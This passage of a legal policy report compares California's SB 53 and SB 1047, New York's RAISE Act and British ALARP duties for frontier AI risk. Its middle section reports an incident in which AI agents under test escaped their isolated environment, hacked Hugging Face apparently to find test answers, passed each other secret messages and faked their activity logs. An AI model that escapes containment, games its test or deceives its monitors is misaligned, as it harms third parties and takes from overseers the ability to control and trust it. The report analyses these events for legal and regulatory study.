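The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the watchdog group the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own framework. The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

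OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were only necessary when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies.

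Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that even if the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

If the Attorney General sued, a court would have to decide how to read an unclear framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the state. But they tend to read penal laws in favor of the defendant, and OpenAI could ask for the same treatment of a document that exposes it to penalties. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, but the unclear words are in OpenAI's framework, not in the Act. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading simply because the text was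 unclear, companies would have even more reason to write vague frameworks.

SB 53 required nothing more of OpenAI if the explanation in its safety report only clarified the framework. But if the explanation narrowed the promise, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI would have had to publish a revised framework and a justification. If such changes didn't count as modifications, a company could amend its framework slightly with every release, in the middle of a long technical document.

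The uncertainty about autonomy also helps OpenAI. On OpenAI's reading of the framework, the state would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, or at least that OpenAI's proxies were not a genuine assessment, and OpenAI says there is no definitive test for autonomy. Under a duty of reasonable care, the state could have argued instead that a reasonable developer that was unsure about autonomy would have added the safeguards anyway, whatever the framework meant.

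The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by mid-November 2026. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called a violation especially embarrassing because the law only requires companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". He may be right that the law requires little, but this case suggests that even a modest promise can be hard to enforce if the company that made it decides what it means.

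### Was the Hugging Face attack a reportable incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards and was running the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. AI agents running on the models got out of that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

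SB 1047 and SB 53 define a reportable incident very differently. Under the 2024 bill, the California Legislature would have required a report of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of four ways. These were a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user", the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a model to cause or enable critical harm. SB 53 mostly waits until someone has been hurt:

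| Event | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Reportable if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Not reportable |
| The developer loses control of a model, and nobody is hurt | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable only if the model deceived the developer and the other conditions on deception are met |
| Loss of control causes a death or injury | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable |

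Under SB 1047, the attack fits most naturally in the category of autonomous behavior, but a lawyer for OpenAI could have argued that the models acted at a user's request. The lawyer could have cited Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objected to descriptions of the models as "rogue". In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she attributed such behavior to faulty reward functions on a task the AI "was directed and given access to do". KQED's account supports the opposite view, because OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

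That point would not have needed settling under SB 1047, because the test environment was itself a technical control and it failed. The failure would also have had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. It probably did, at least while agents with strong hacking abilities were loose on the internet without their developer's knowledge. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he is probably right as far as reporting is concerned.

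SB 53 is harder to apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its definition of a reportable incident, which New York and Illinois share, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Three of the four categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

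Arnold and Llerena thought the evaluation condition was arguably met, since the test was meant to measure hacking and not deception. They were less sure about deception, because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so the attack was far less serious than a disaster that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage.

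They published this in July, and later evidence strengthens the case for deception. Mission Local reports that, according to the research nonprofit METR, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are a clear example of deceiving a monitor.

The condition on catastrophic risk may also be easier to meet than Arnold and Llerena suggest. An incident can demonstrate a risk without causing much harm, as a near miss between two airliners does. If the fourth category required serious harm, it would add little to the other three. SB 53 also lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and this incident involved both. So OpenAI may have had a duty to report once it learned about the faked logs, though a court could reasonably disagree.

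No filing with California's Office of Emergency Services about the attack has become public. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, says that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The absence of a public filing is only weak evidence that none was made, because incident reports are confidential, and the office's anonymized annual summary may not show whether there was one.

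The state would not necessarily have learned much from a report. On the reporting form, a company gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's voluntary account contained more. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still have needed to know, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, whether there had been similar incidents before and how long OpenAI took to notice. They argue that a law should not require companies to establish deception or increased risk before reporting, because reports are meant to help officials find such things out.

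### What would each bill have required of OpenAI?

No court has applied SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, New York's ban or SB 53 to the attack, so the comparison here is this report's own analysis. It assumes that the models were large enough for each bill to cover. It also relies partly on unproven allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November 2026.

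SB 1047 would have imposed the clearest duty before the test. Developers would have had to take reasonable care, starting before training, to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This duty had no exception for evaluation, so it would have applied while OpenAI tested its models. The bill's separate ban on unreasonable risk did exempt the "reasonable evaluation" of a model, but the state could have argued that a test in a leaky environment did not qualify.

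Under the Hand formula, the case for more precautions looks strong. According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and that they often behaved destructively or deceptively to complete a task. It had removed safeguards it puts on its public models. In the weeks before the attack, it also ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Better isolation, and someone watching closely enough to stop the test, would have been a small burden compared with the harm such agents could do.

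OpenAI's two main answers would have been that the state had to show an unreasonable risk of critical harm, not just of a break-in, and that OpenAI's rivals faced the same problem. An OpenAI spokesperson said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that "every major AI lab" had identified the challenge. SB 1047 made the comparison with competitors relevant but not conclusive, so the second answer would have been only a partial defense.

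If the state had proved a breach, it could probably also have sought a civil penalty, because the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have met the bill's requirement of actual harm.

The June 2025 text of New York's ban covered only deployment, and its definition of deployment excluded evaluation. OpenAI could therefore have tested a very dangerous model in a poor environment without breaking the ban. This is a weakness because companies often run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards during testing.

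SB 53 would have required OpenAI to do whatever it promised in its framework. The complaint says OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict control and constant oversight. If that assurance was in the framework, failing to provide the oversight was a violation. If it appeared elsewhere, the state could still argue that it was a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If OpenAI never gave the assurance, SB 53 did not require constant oversight.

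SB 1047 would have given OpenAI 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the company learned of it or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The complaint says earlier signs were "ignored or missed", and the deadline would depend on which. If employees saw the signs and ignored them, the deadline may have passed weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If nobody noticed them, the 72 hours probably started only when OpenAI traced the attack to its own models. New York's June text had a similar list of incidents and the same deadline.

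Reasonable care would also have required more of OpenAI in the next test. Before July, OpenAI might have argued that it could not foresee an escape on this scale, but it could not have argued that afterwards, and repeating the same test in the same environment would have been very hard to defend. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the repeat test.

New York's ban would have become relevant when OpenAI decided whether to release the model. The attack was evidence of what the model could do without instructions from a person. OpenAI could have replied that the public version would have the safeguards the test version lacked. A court would then have had to judge the risk that remained with those safeguards. The bill's conditions about other people's crimes would not have helped OpenAI with harm the model might do by itself.

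SB 53 required OpenAI to change its tests only if the company's own framework did. The company said it was strengthening its controls on agents and building more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A reasonable developer would probably have done the same, but under SB 53 OpenAI could have chosen to do less. The duty to summarize assessments of internal use also guaranteed little. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that must report only the assessments it makes has a reason to make fewer or less rigorous ones.

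### Enforcement outside SB 53

The officials who responded to the attack turned mostly to older laws. On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to Altman that OpenAI had let a model loose "without reasonable controls or oversight". They said the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They demanded that it preserve its records and stop such tests until it could show it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way". None of the 15 states has a transparency law like California's, but their attorneys general asked for something close to reasonable care.

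OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California later in August to strengthen SB 53. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who sponsored the three state laws, asked the leading companies in September to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. They said they did not intend the pact to replace government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

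California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of his complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, but not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that its testing is a public nuisance. He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", a term from negligence law. California courts generally require a public nuisance to be a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's rights, and they weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct. A court may therefore have to consider a question similar to the one in New York's repealed ban, but apply it to testing, which the ban did not cover.

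The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53's penalty section does not mention. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants the company to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. The state is also seeking $2,500 per violation, so it would have to prove 400 violations to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders would matter much more than either sum.

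## How would each standard judge the same safeguard?

The public does not know how likely the escape behind the Hugging Face attack was, or what better isolation would have cost, so that case cannot show exactly where the standards diverge. A hypothetical example can. Suppose a developer estimates that its new model has a 0.3% chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 5,000 people. It values each death at $2 million, which makes the harm $10 billion. A safeguard, say a second filter on the model's answers with staff to review what it blocks, would cut the chance to 0.1%. The safeguard's expected benefit is the reduction in probability times the size of the harm:

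(0.3% − 0.1%) × $10 billion = $20 million a year

If the safeguard costs $12 million a year, the developer must add it under both the Hand formula and ALARP, because it costs less than the harm it would avert.

If the safeguard costs $50 million, the developer can leave it out under the Hand formula but might not be able to under ALARP, which excuses the developer only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. How far the cost may exceed the benefit depends on the "disproportion factor" that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies. Here the cost is 2.5 times the $20 million benefit. With a factor of 3, the developer would have to add any safeguard costing up to $60 million, including this one. At $300 million, the cost is 15 times the benefit, so the developer could refuse even with a factor of 10, which sets the limit at $200 million.

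| Yearly cost | Hand formula (limit $20 million) | ALARP, factor of 3 (limit $60 million) | ALARP, factor of 10 (limit $200 million) | New York's ban | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | Required | Required | Required | Depends on the remaining risk | Required only if the framework promises it |
| $50 million | Not required | Required | Required | Depends on the remaining risk | Required only if the framework promises it |
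| $300 million | Not required | Not required | Not required | Depends on the remaining risk | Required only if the framework promises it |

SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have produced results similar to those in the Hand column, but a developer without the $50 million safeguard would have looked worse if all its rivals had paid for it.

Under New York's ban, a court would have judged the release, not the safeguard. Even with the safeguard, the attack has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, which amounts to $10 million of expected annual harm. If the model is worth billions to the public, a court might well find that risk reasonable. But it might also decide that no commercial product justifies a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing 5,000 people. The developer would then have to hold the model back, even if it had bought every safeguard that the Hand formula or ALARP required.

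The safeguard's cost would still have mattered indirectly. If a developer skips a $12 million safeguard and releases a model with a 0.3% risk, a court could call that risk unreasonable because removing most of it would have cost so little. That argument is much weaker if the safeguard costs $300 million.

Under SB 53, the developer must provide the safeguard if its framework promises it and may refuse if the framework doesn't mention it, whether the safeguard costs nothing or $300 million.

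### Where the disproportion factors come from

HSE calls the factors "rules of thumb" in its principles for cost-benefit analysis. Its nuclear safety staff took them from HSE's submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The factor is up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. In an example about an explosion, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* adds that a factor above 10 is unlikely and that the employer must justify a smaller one.

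All of this is guidance that HSE writes for its inspectors, not law. If Lord Mance was right that the British duty is roughly the same as the common-law duty, the factor should be close to 1, and the $50 million safeguard would be optional in Britain too.

The factor of 3 also fits poorly, because most victims of an AI-assisted attack would be members of the public. If HSE considered the risk to them low, the factor would be 2 and the limit $40 million, so the developer could refuse the $50 million safeguard. If HSE considered the risk high, the developer would have to add it.

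HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* supports both classifications. A 0.3% yearly chance of 5,000 deaths averages 15 deaths a year, or a risk of about 1 in 23 million for each of some 340 million Americans. HSE treats anything below one in a million as broadly acceptable. But it also regards the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. The risk in the example is 15 times that limit without the safeguard and five times with it.

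HSE offers this limit as a guideline for major industrial sites and warns against treating it as a rigid benchmark. Still, it resembles New York's ban in setting an upper limit on risk that applies before anyone compares costs. The British limit is stricter in one respect, because HSE regards a risk above it as unacceptable whatever the activity's benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A New York court could have weighed the benefits when deciding whether a risk was "unreasonable".

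HSE's since-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for chemical plants and other major hazard sites, said that operators must reduce an intolerable risk to individuals almost regardless of cost. It also said that HSE's policy was not to force operators to reduce risks that were intolerable only because many people might die at once. The AI example involves that kind of risk, so an inspector following the guidance might have encouraged the developer to add the $12 million safeguard but would not have forced it to.

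### What counts as a cost

HSE's checklist counts only the costs that the employer bears. According to *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* (Wright, 2003), the Hand formula also includes the benefits that people forgo when someone takes the precaution. Suppose the filter costs $12 million to run but also blocks legitimate questions about biology, which costs researchers $15 million. The burden under the Hand formula is then $27 million, and the developer may leave the filter out. HSE would still count $12 million and expect the developer to add it, even with a factor of 1. This difference is realistic for AI models because a filter that blocks dangerous answers usually blocks some useful ones.

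The standards also differ when the developer can choose between two safeguards. Suppose a simpler filter costs $10 million a year and cuts the chance of the attack to 0.15%, a benefit of $15 million. The $50 million safeguard would add only $5 million of benefit for another $40 million, so the Hand formula would not require it. But HSE tells its staff to compare each option with the present situation. Measured that way, the $50 million safeguard costs 2.5 times its $20 million benefit. HSE expects the option that leaves the least risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate, so with a factor of 3 the developer would have to choose the $50 million safeguard.

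If HSE had already recognised the safeguard as good practice, the developer could not use a cost-benefit analysis to justify leaving it out, however expensive it was. The developer would have to show that an alternative worked at least as well.

### If the estimate is wrong

HSE's checklist gives a worked example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. An analysis put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life would be worth £9,283. Multiplying that by a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000.

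The answer depends heavily on the figure of 1 in 100,000. Chemical engineers can base such a figure on failure records for valves and tanks, but an AI developer has no record of mass-casualty attacks with frontier models, so the 0.3% and 0.1% in the hypothetical example would be educated guesses. The safeguard's benefit would be $2 million if the true chances are ten times lower and $200 million if they are ten times higher.

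| True chance of the attack | Benefit, and limit under the Hand formula | Limit with a factor of 3 | Limit with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower than estimated | $2 million | $6 million | $20 million |
| As estimated | $20 million | $60 million | $200 million |
| Ten times higher than estimated | $200 million | $600 million | $2 billion |

The developer doesn't have to buy the $50 million safeguard under the low figure, even with a factor of 10, but does under the high figure, even with the Hand formula. Moving from the Hand formula to the strictest version of ALARP multiplies the spending limit by ten, while the error in the estimate can change it a hundredfold.

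HSE deals with this partly by asking for a sensitivity analysis, in which the employer varies its assumptions to see whether the answer changes. According to the checklist, some inputs can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. If a cost exceeds the limit by a smaller factor, the employer has no compelling case for refusing the measure unless it has already used the most cautious figures. The $300 million safeguard is only 1.5 times the strictest limit, so the developer could not rely on the last row of the first table without showing that its 0.3% was a cautious estimate.

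A developer could also average the possibilities. If the benefit is equally likely to be $2 million, $20 million or $200 million, the average is $74 million, so the $50 million safeguard passes the Hand formula after all. But a plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that a fact is more likely than not, and there is a two-in-three chance that the benefit is $20 million or less. She would therefore lose if she tried to prove that the benefit exceeded $50 million. She should argue instead that a reasonable developer acts on the average, because a small chance of a very high risk is a good reason to spend money. Whether a court accepts this argument could matter more than whether it multiplies by 1 or by 3.

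### Who proves it, who decides, and when

| | Who has to prove what | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The injured person proves that the developer should have added the safeguard | Usually a jury | After harm |
| SB 1047 | The Attorney General proves a lack of reasonable care or, for the ban, an unreasonable risk | A court | Before harm for an injunction; after harm or an imminent threat for a civil penalty |
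| New York's ban | The Attorney General proves that deployment created an unreasonable risk | A court | From deployment, with or without harm |
| ALARP in Britain | The employer proves that it was not reasonably practicable to do more | An HSE inspector, then a court if there is a prosecution | From the design stage, with or without harm |
| SB 53 | The Attorney General proves that the developer broke its own framework | The developer sets the standard and a court enforces it | As soon as the developer breaks its promise |

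Neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act had a clause that moved the burden of proof to the developer. Suppose California had sued over the $12 million safeguard, and its expert put the benefit at $20 million while the company's expert put it at $2 million. If the court could not tell which was right, the state would lose. In a British prosecution, the employer would lose, because section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* puts the burden on the accused.

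The burden of proof also affects a developer's incentive to estimate the probability of harm. A company that never makes an estimate leaves the state with less evidence if the state must prove the probability, but has a serious problem if it must prove the probability itself. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the enrolled SB 1047, partly addressed this without reversing the burden. It would have required a developer's yearly compliance statement to assess the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms its model might reasonably cause, and the state could then have used that assessment against the developer. The New York State Senate bill had no such annual assessment, but it expressly preserved a developer's right to argue that some other person or factor was responsible for the harm.

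SB 53 avoids nearly all of this. The Attorney General has to show that the framework promised a second filter and that the company did not install one. He can do that without knowing whether the attack had a 3% or a 0.03% chance.

Who decides the case also affects how a standard works in practice. Jaeger notes in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* that juries typically decide whether care was reasonable in a negligence case. Jurors see a single case, after people have died, and may find it hard to believe that the chance was ever only 0.3%. A judge considering an injunction under SB 1047 or New York's ban would have faced the opposite difficulty, because the state would have been asking her to stop a profitable product that had hurt nobody. SB 1047 did not specify whether a jury would hear a claim for civil penalties.

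An inspector from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can compare many sites and act without waiting for a lawsuit. Where the law requires a company to submit a safety case or plan, HSE can reject a design that doesn't reduce the risk enough, ask for a different option, or use its powers to stop further work. Changing a design at that stage usually costs much less than changing it later. If the company disagrees, the courts ultimately decide whether it has complied.

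Timing matters most when the harm is rare. A developer that leaves out the safeguard in the example has about a 97% chance of getting through ten years without the attack, in which case it would face no negligence claim over the missing safeguard. Fear of a lawsuit may still persuade the developer to add the safeguard, but only if the developer takes a 3% chance seriously. New York's ban would have let the state act in any of those ten years if it found out about the risk.

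### Do courts really calculate this way?

American courts hardly ever apply Learned Hand's test. Wright found that Hand mentioned it in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and never used it to decide whether anyone had been negligent. Between 1947 and July 2002, New York's state courts cited the barge case three times, and California's cited it at most twice. Hand introduced the algebra cautiously, writing that "possibly it serves to bring this notion into relief". *Sleight of Hand* notes that he also warned readers not to expect anything like precise application.

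Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, says that appellate cases typically interpret negligence in terms of costs and benefits, although standard jury instructions leave out the Hand formula. Grady (2019), in *The American Negligence Rule*, goes further and treats cost-benefit analysis as the main constraint on what juries may find. Wright's citation counts are good evidence that courts don't use the formula, but weaker evidence that they don't weigh costs against risks, since a judge can do that without citing Hand.

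Wright's stronger objection is that the formula ignores who gains and who is in danger. In the example, the developer saves $50 million a year and strangers bear the risk. Wright argues that most people think it unjust to put others in substantial danger for one's own profit, even if the profit exceeds the expected harm, and that companies thought to have done this often have to pay punitive damages. SB 1047 allowed such damages, so an internal memo that rejected the safeguard because $50 million is more than $20 million could have been the state's strongest evidence, even though the memo applied the Hand formula correctly.

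He also describes a "disproportionate-cost" test in some British and American negligence cases. In his reading, the drafters of the first Restatement (1934) wanted to excuse the inherent risks of a valuable activity only if the risks were not too serious, the benefits significantly outweighed them, and the people running the activity reduced them as far as possible without significantly impairing the benefits. On that view, a developer would have to adopt a $50 million safeguard that leaves a successful model just as useful. A negligence court could then reach the same result as ALARP in the middle row of the first table.

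Negligence law can also give more weight to a catastrophe than the Hand formula does. Under the formula, a 0.3% chance of losing $10 billion counts as much as a 30% chance of losing $100 million, since both come to $30 million. A jury can treat the first as much worse, because society can recover from a $100 million loss far more easily than from 5,000 deaths in one attack. It is unclear how much worse a jury would consider it. HSE's withdrawn guidance for major hazard sites reported that research had questioned adding a mathematical weight for many deaths at once, and preferred to count expected deaths. Jaeger writes that little is known about whether US jurors understand reasonableness as legal theorists do. A developer that relied on the formula to leave out the $50 million safeguard could not be confident that a jury would agree.

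## Why did American drafters not use an ALARP duty?

None of the three AI bills adopted ALARP, although the standard, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies it, seems an obvious option for a law about mass-casualty risks.

### What the drafters said

The sponsors of SB 1047 explained why they chose reasonable care, but they did not say why they passed over ALARP. Calvin pointed out in his overview of the August 2024 amendments that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort liability. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* calls both "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" extremely common legal standards. Neither document mentions ALARP or reasonable practicability.

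In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection surveyed approaches to managing AI risk. It covered a federal risk management framework, a White House blueprint, the principles of an advocacy group called TechEquity, and the Asilomar Principles, which AI researchers and others discussed at a 2017 conference. The committee did not mention British safety law in that survey, though it did compare the bill's computing threshold with the European Union's.

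No sponsor of the three bills appears to have said publicly that they considered an ALARP duty and decided against it. The drafters may have done so in private, but it is at least as likely that nobody proposed one. Any fuller explanation is an inference from what the sponsors did say and from what happened when other American lawmakers and regulators considered similar duties.

### Familiar words

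American legislators knew "unreasonable risk" from federal statutes as well as from accident law. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 defines vehicle safety as protection of the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury in an accident. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 allows a federal commission to set standards to prevent or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury, and to ban a product if no feasible standard would protect the public. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict chemicals that present an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.

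"Unreasonable risk" needed less explanation than ALARP because it already appeared in laws on cars and chemicals. Legislators who had seen it there were less likely to ask what it meant. An ALARP clause would have needed a definition, and someone would have had to decide how far a precaution's cost must exceed its benefit to be grossly disproportionate.

The drafters may have been wrong not to ask what "unreasonable risk" means, because the phrase has no single settled meaning. Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA had to weigh costs and choose the least burdensome restriction that would protect people adequately. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban, partly because the EPA had not shown that milder restrictions would be inadequate. Congress changed the law in 2016. The EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering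 costs or other factors unrelated to risk, and it considers costs only when choosing the restriction. A New York court that used this law to interpret the RAISE Act would have found a test that ignores a product's benefits, whereas the Restatement weighs them.

The federal statutes also mostly leave the weighing to an agency, which studies the risk, hears from the public and writes a rule that manufacturers must follow. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act would have applied "unreasonable risk" directly to developers, with no rule in between. The federal precedents made the phrase easier to accept, but they would not have helped a developer much in deciding whether it could release a model.

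Tort law gave the sponsors a better argument for reasonable care than for ALARP. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says developers are already liable for failing to take reasonable care, and that the bill gives them more clarity than existing law. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) likewise says that SB 1047 would have created duties of reasonable care or "codified and more concretely specified" duties that developers already had. The sponsors could therefore tell worried companies that the bill mostly held them to their existing obligations. They could not have said this about ALARP, because American tort law does not generally require a company to keep paying for safeguards until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

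### American duties that resemble ALARP

Some American safety rules come close to ALARP, and one is stricter. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Labor Department sets standards for toxic substances through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It must choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no worker suffers material harm to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure.

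In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the cotton industry challenged OSHA's limits on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease. The industry argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the limits' costs and benefits. The Supreme Court disagreed, reading the statute's word "feasible" to mean "capable of being done". It held that Congress had already decided how to weigh costs against benefits by putting workers' health above every other consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable.

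This is stricter than ALARP because it can require a safeguard whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it reduces, as long as the industry can install it and survive the expense. If a similar rule covered AI, a regulator could require the $300 million safeguard from the earlier example, even though a developer could refuse it under the strictest version of ALARP.

The feasibility rule has limits that ALARP lacks. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court held that OSHA must find a significant risk before setting a limit. The lead opinion suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might well be significant, while one in a billion clearly would not be. The duty to go as far as feasible also falls on OSHA, not the employer. OSHA set a limit of 200 micrograms of cotton dust per cubic metre of air for yarn manufacturing. A mill that met it did not have to go lower, whereas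 a British employer would have to keep looking for further ways to reduce the risk.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) radiation rules are closer to ALARP in this respect. They set maximum doses but have also long required licensees to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). A hospital whose staff are all below the maximum must still use practical procedures and equipment to reduce exposure further.

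ALARA, however, has no gross disproportion test. Under the NRC's definition, licensees must take into account the state of technology, the economics of improvements in relation to public health benefits, and other social considerations. For radioactive releases from power reactors, the NRC set an interim value of $1,000 for each person-rem avoided (person-rems measure the total dose to everyone exposed). An operator had to add available equipment if the dose it avoided, valued at that rate, justified its cost. This is nearly the Hand formula, except that a regulator sets the value of the loss, L, in advance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the standard, so ALARA was a less secure precedent by the time New York passed the RAISE Act.

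The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, gives NASA's "as safe as reasonably practicable" requirement as another example in *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014). In slides for a public meeting in California, the Board (2014) cited NASA and the NRC to argue that the British approach was "not foreign to the U.S."

The Board was right, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain why the AI bills left out ALARP. An expert federal agency applies each of these duties. OSHA inspects workplaces, the NRC licenses reactors, and NASA runs its own missions. But no state had an agency with comparable expertise in frontier AI.

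### The refinery fire in Richmond

California had a chance to adopt ALARP by name a decade before SB 1047. On August 6, 2012, a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. A cloud of flammable vapor engulfed 19 employees and ignited, but all escaped and narrowly avoided serious injury. About 15,000 people nearby later sought medical treatment.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, Chevron's technical staff had recommended replacing the pipe with a more corrosion-resistant material, but in 2006 the company limited the change to a small section. California's rules required refineries to identify, evaluate and control hazards, but did not specify how far they had to reduce the risk or require them to check that their safeguards worked. The state never cited Chevron for failing to make that check.

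In April 2013, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that California require refineries to analyze their safeguards with the goal of reducing the risk of major accidents to ALARP. That December, the Board's draft report *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area* (2013) went further, urging the state to replace its "patchwork" of rules with a regime like Britain's. Each refinery would have to write a safety case showing that it had reduced its risks to ALARP, and could operate only if a regulator accepted the safety case.

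KQED's *US Chemical Safety Board Delays Decision on Safety Regulations* (2014) reports that Catherine Reheis-Boyd, who led the Western States Petroleum Association, an oil industry group, wrote that moving too quickly could add complexity and confusion to successful safety programs. Board member Mark Griffon also had doubts, including about whether California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, had the legal authority to run such a regime.

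On January 15, 2014, the Board voted 2 to 1 to postpone its decision. The Center for Public Integrity (2014) called the vote a defeat and attributed the disagreement to the safety case recommendation. East Bay Express' *Feds Delay Safety Overhaul for Oil Refineries, Including Chevron’s Richmond Facility* disputes the common reading that the Board had rejected the idea. Beth Rosenberg, who voted with Griffon, said they wanted to strengthen the report, and both had earlier expressed interest in safety cases. The later record only partly supports her account, because the Board returned to the subject but never recommended a safety case regime by name.

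The Board had asked its staff for evidence that safety cases work. The staff pointed out that reported oil and gas leaks in the British North Sea had fallen since 2000. They also cited a presidential commission's finding that offshore death rates between 2004 and 2009 were more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. But they conceded that major accidents are too rare to count reliably, and that in a 1999 study the effect of the rules had been hard to separate from the effects of changes in drilling and oil prices. An AI drafter would have had even less evidence, since there have been no mass-casualty accidents involving frontier models to compare.

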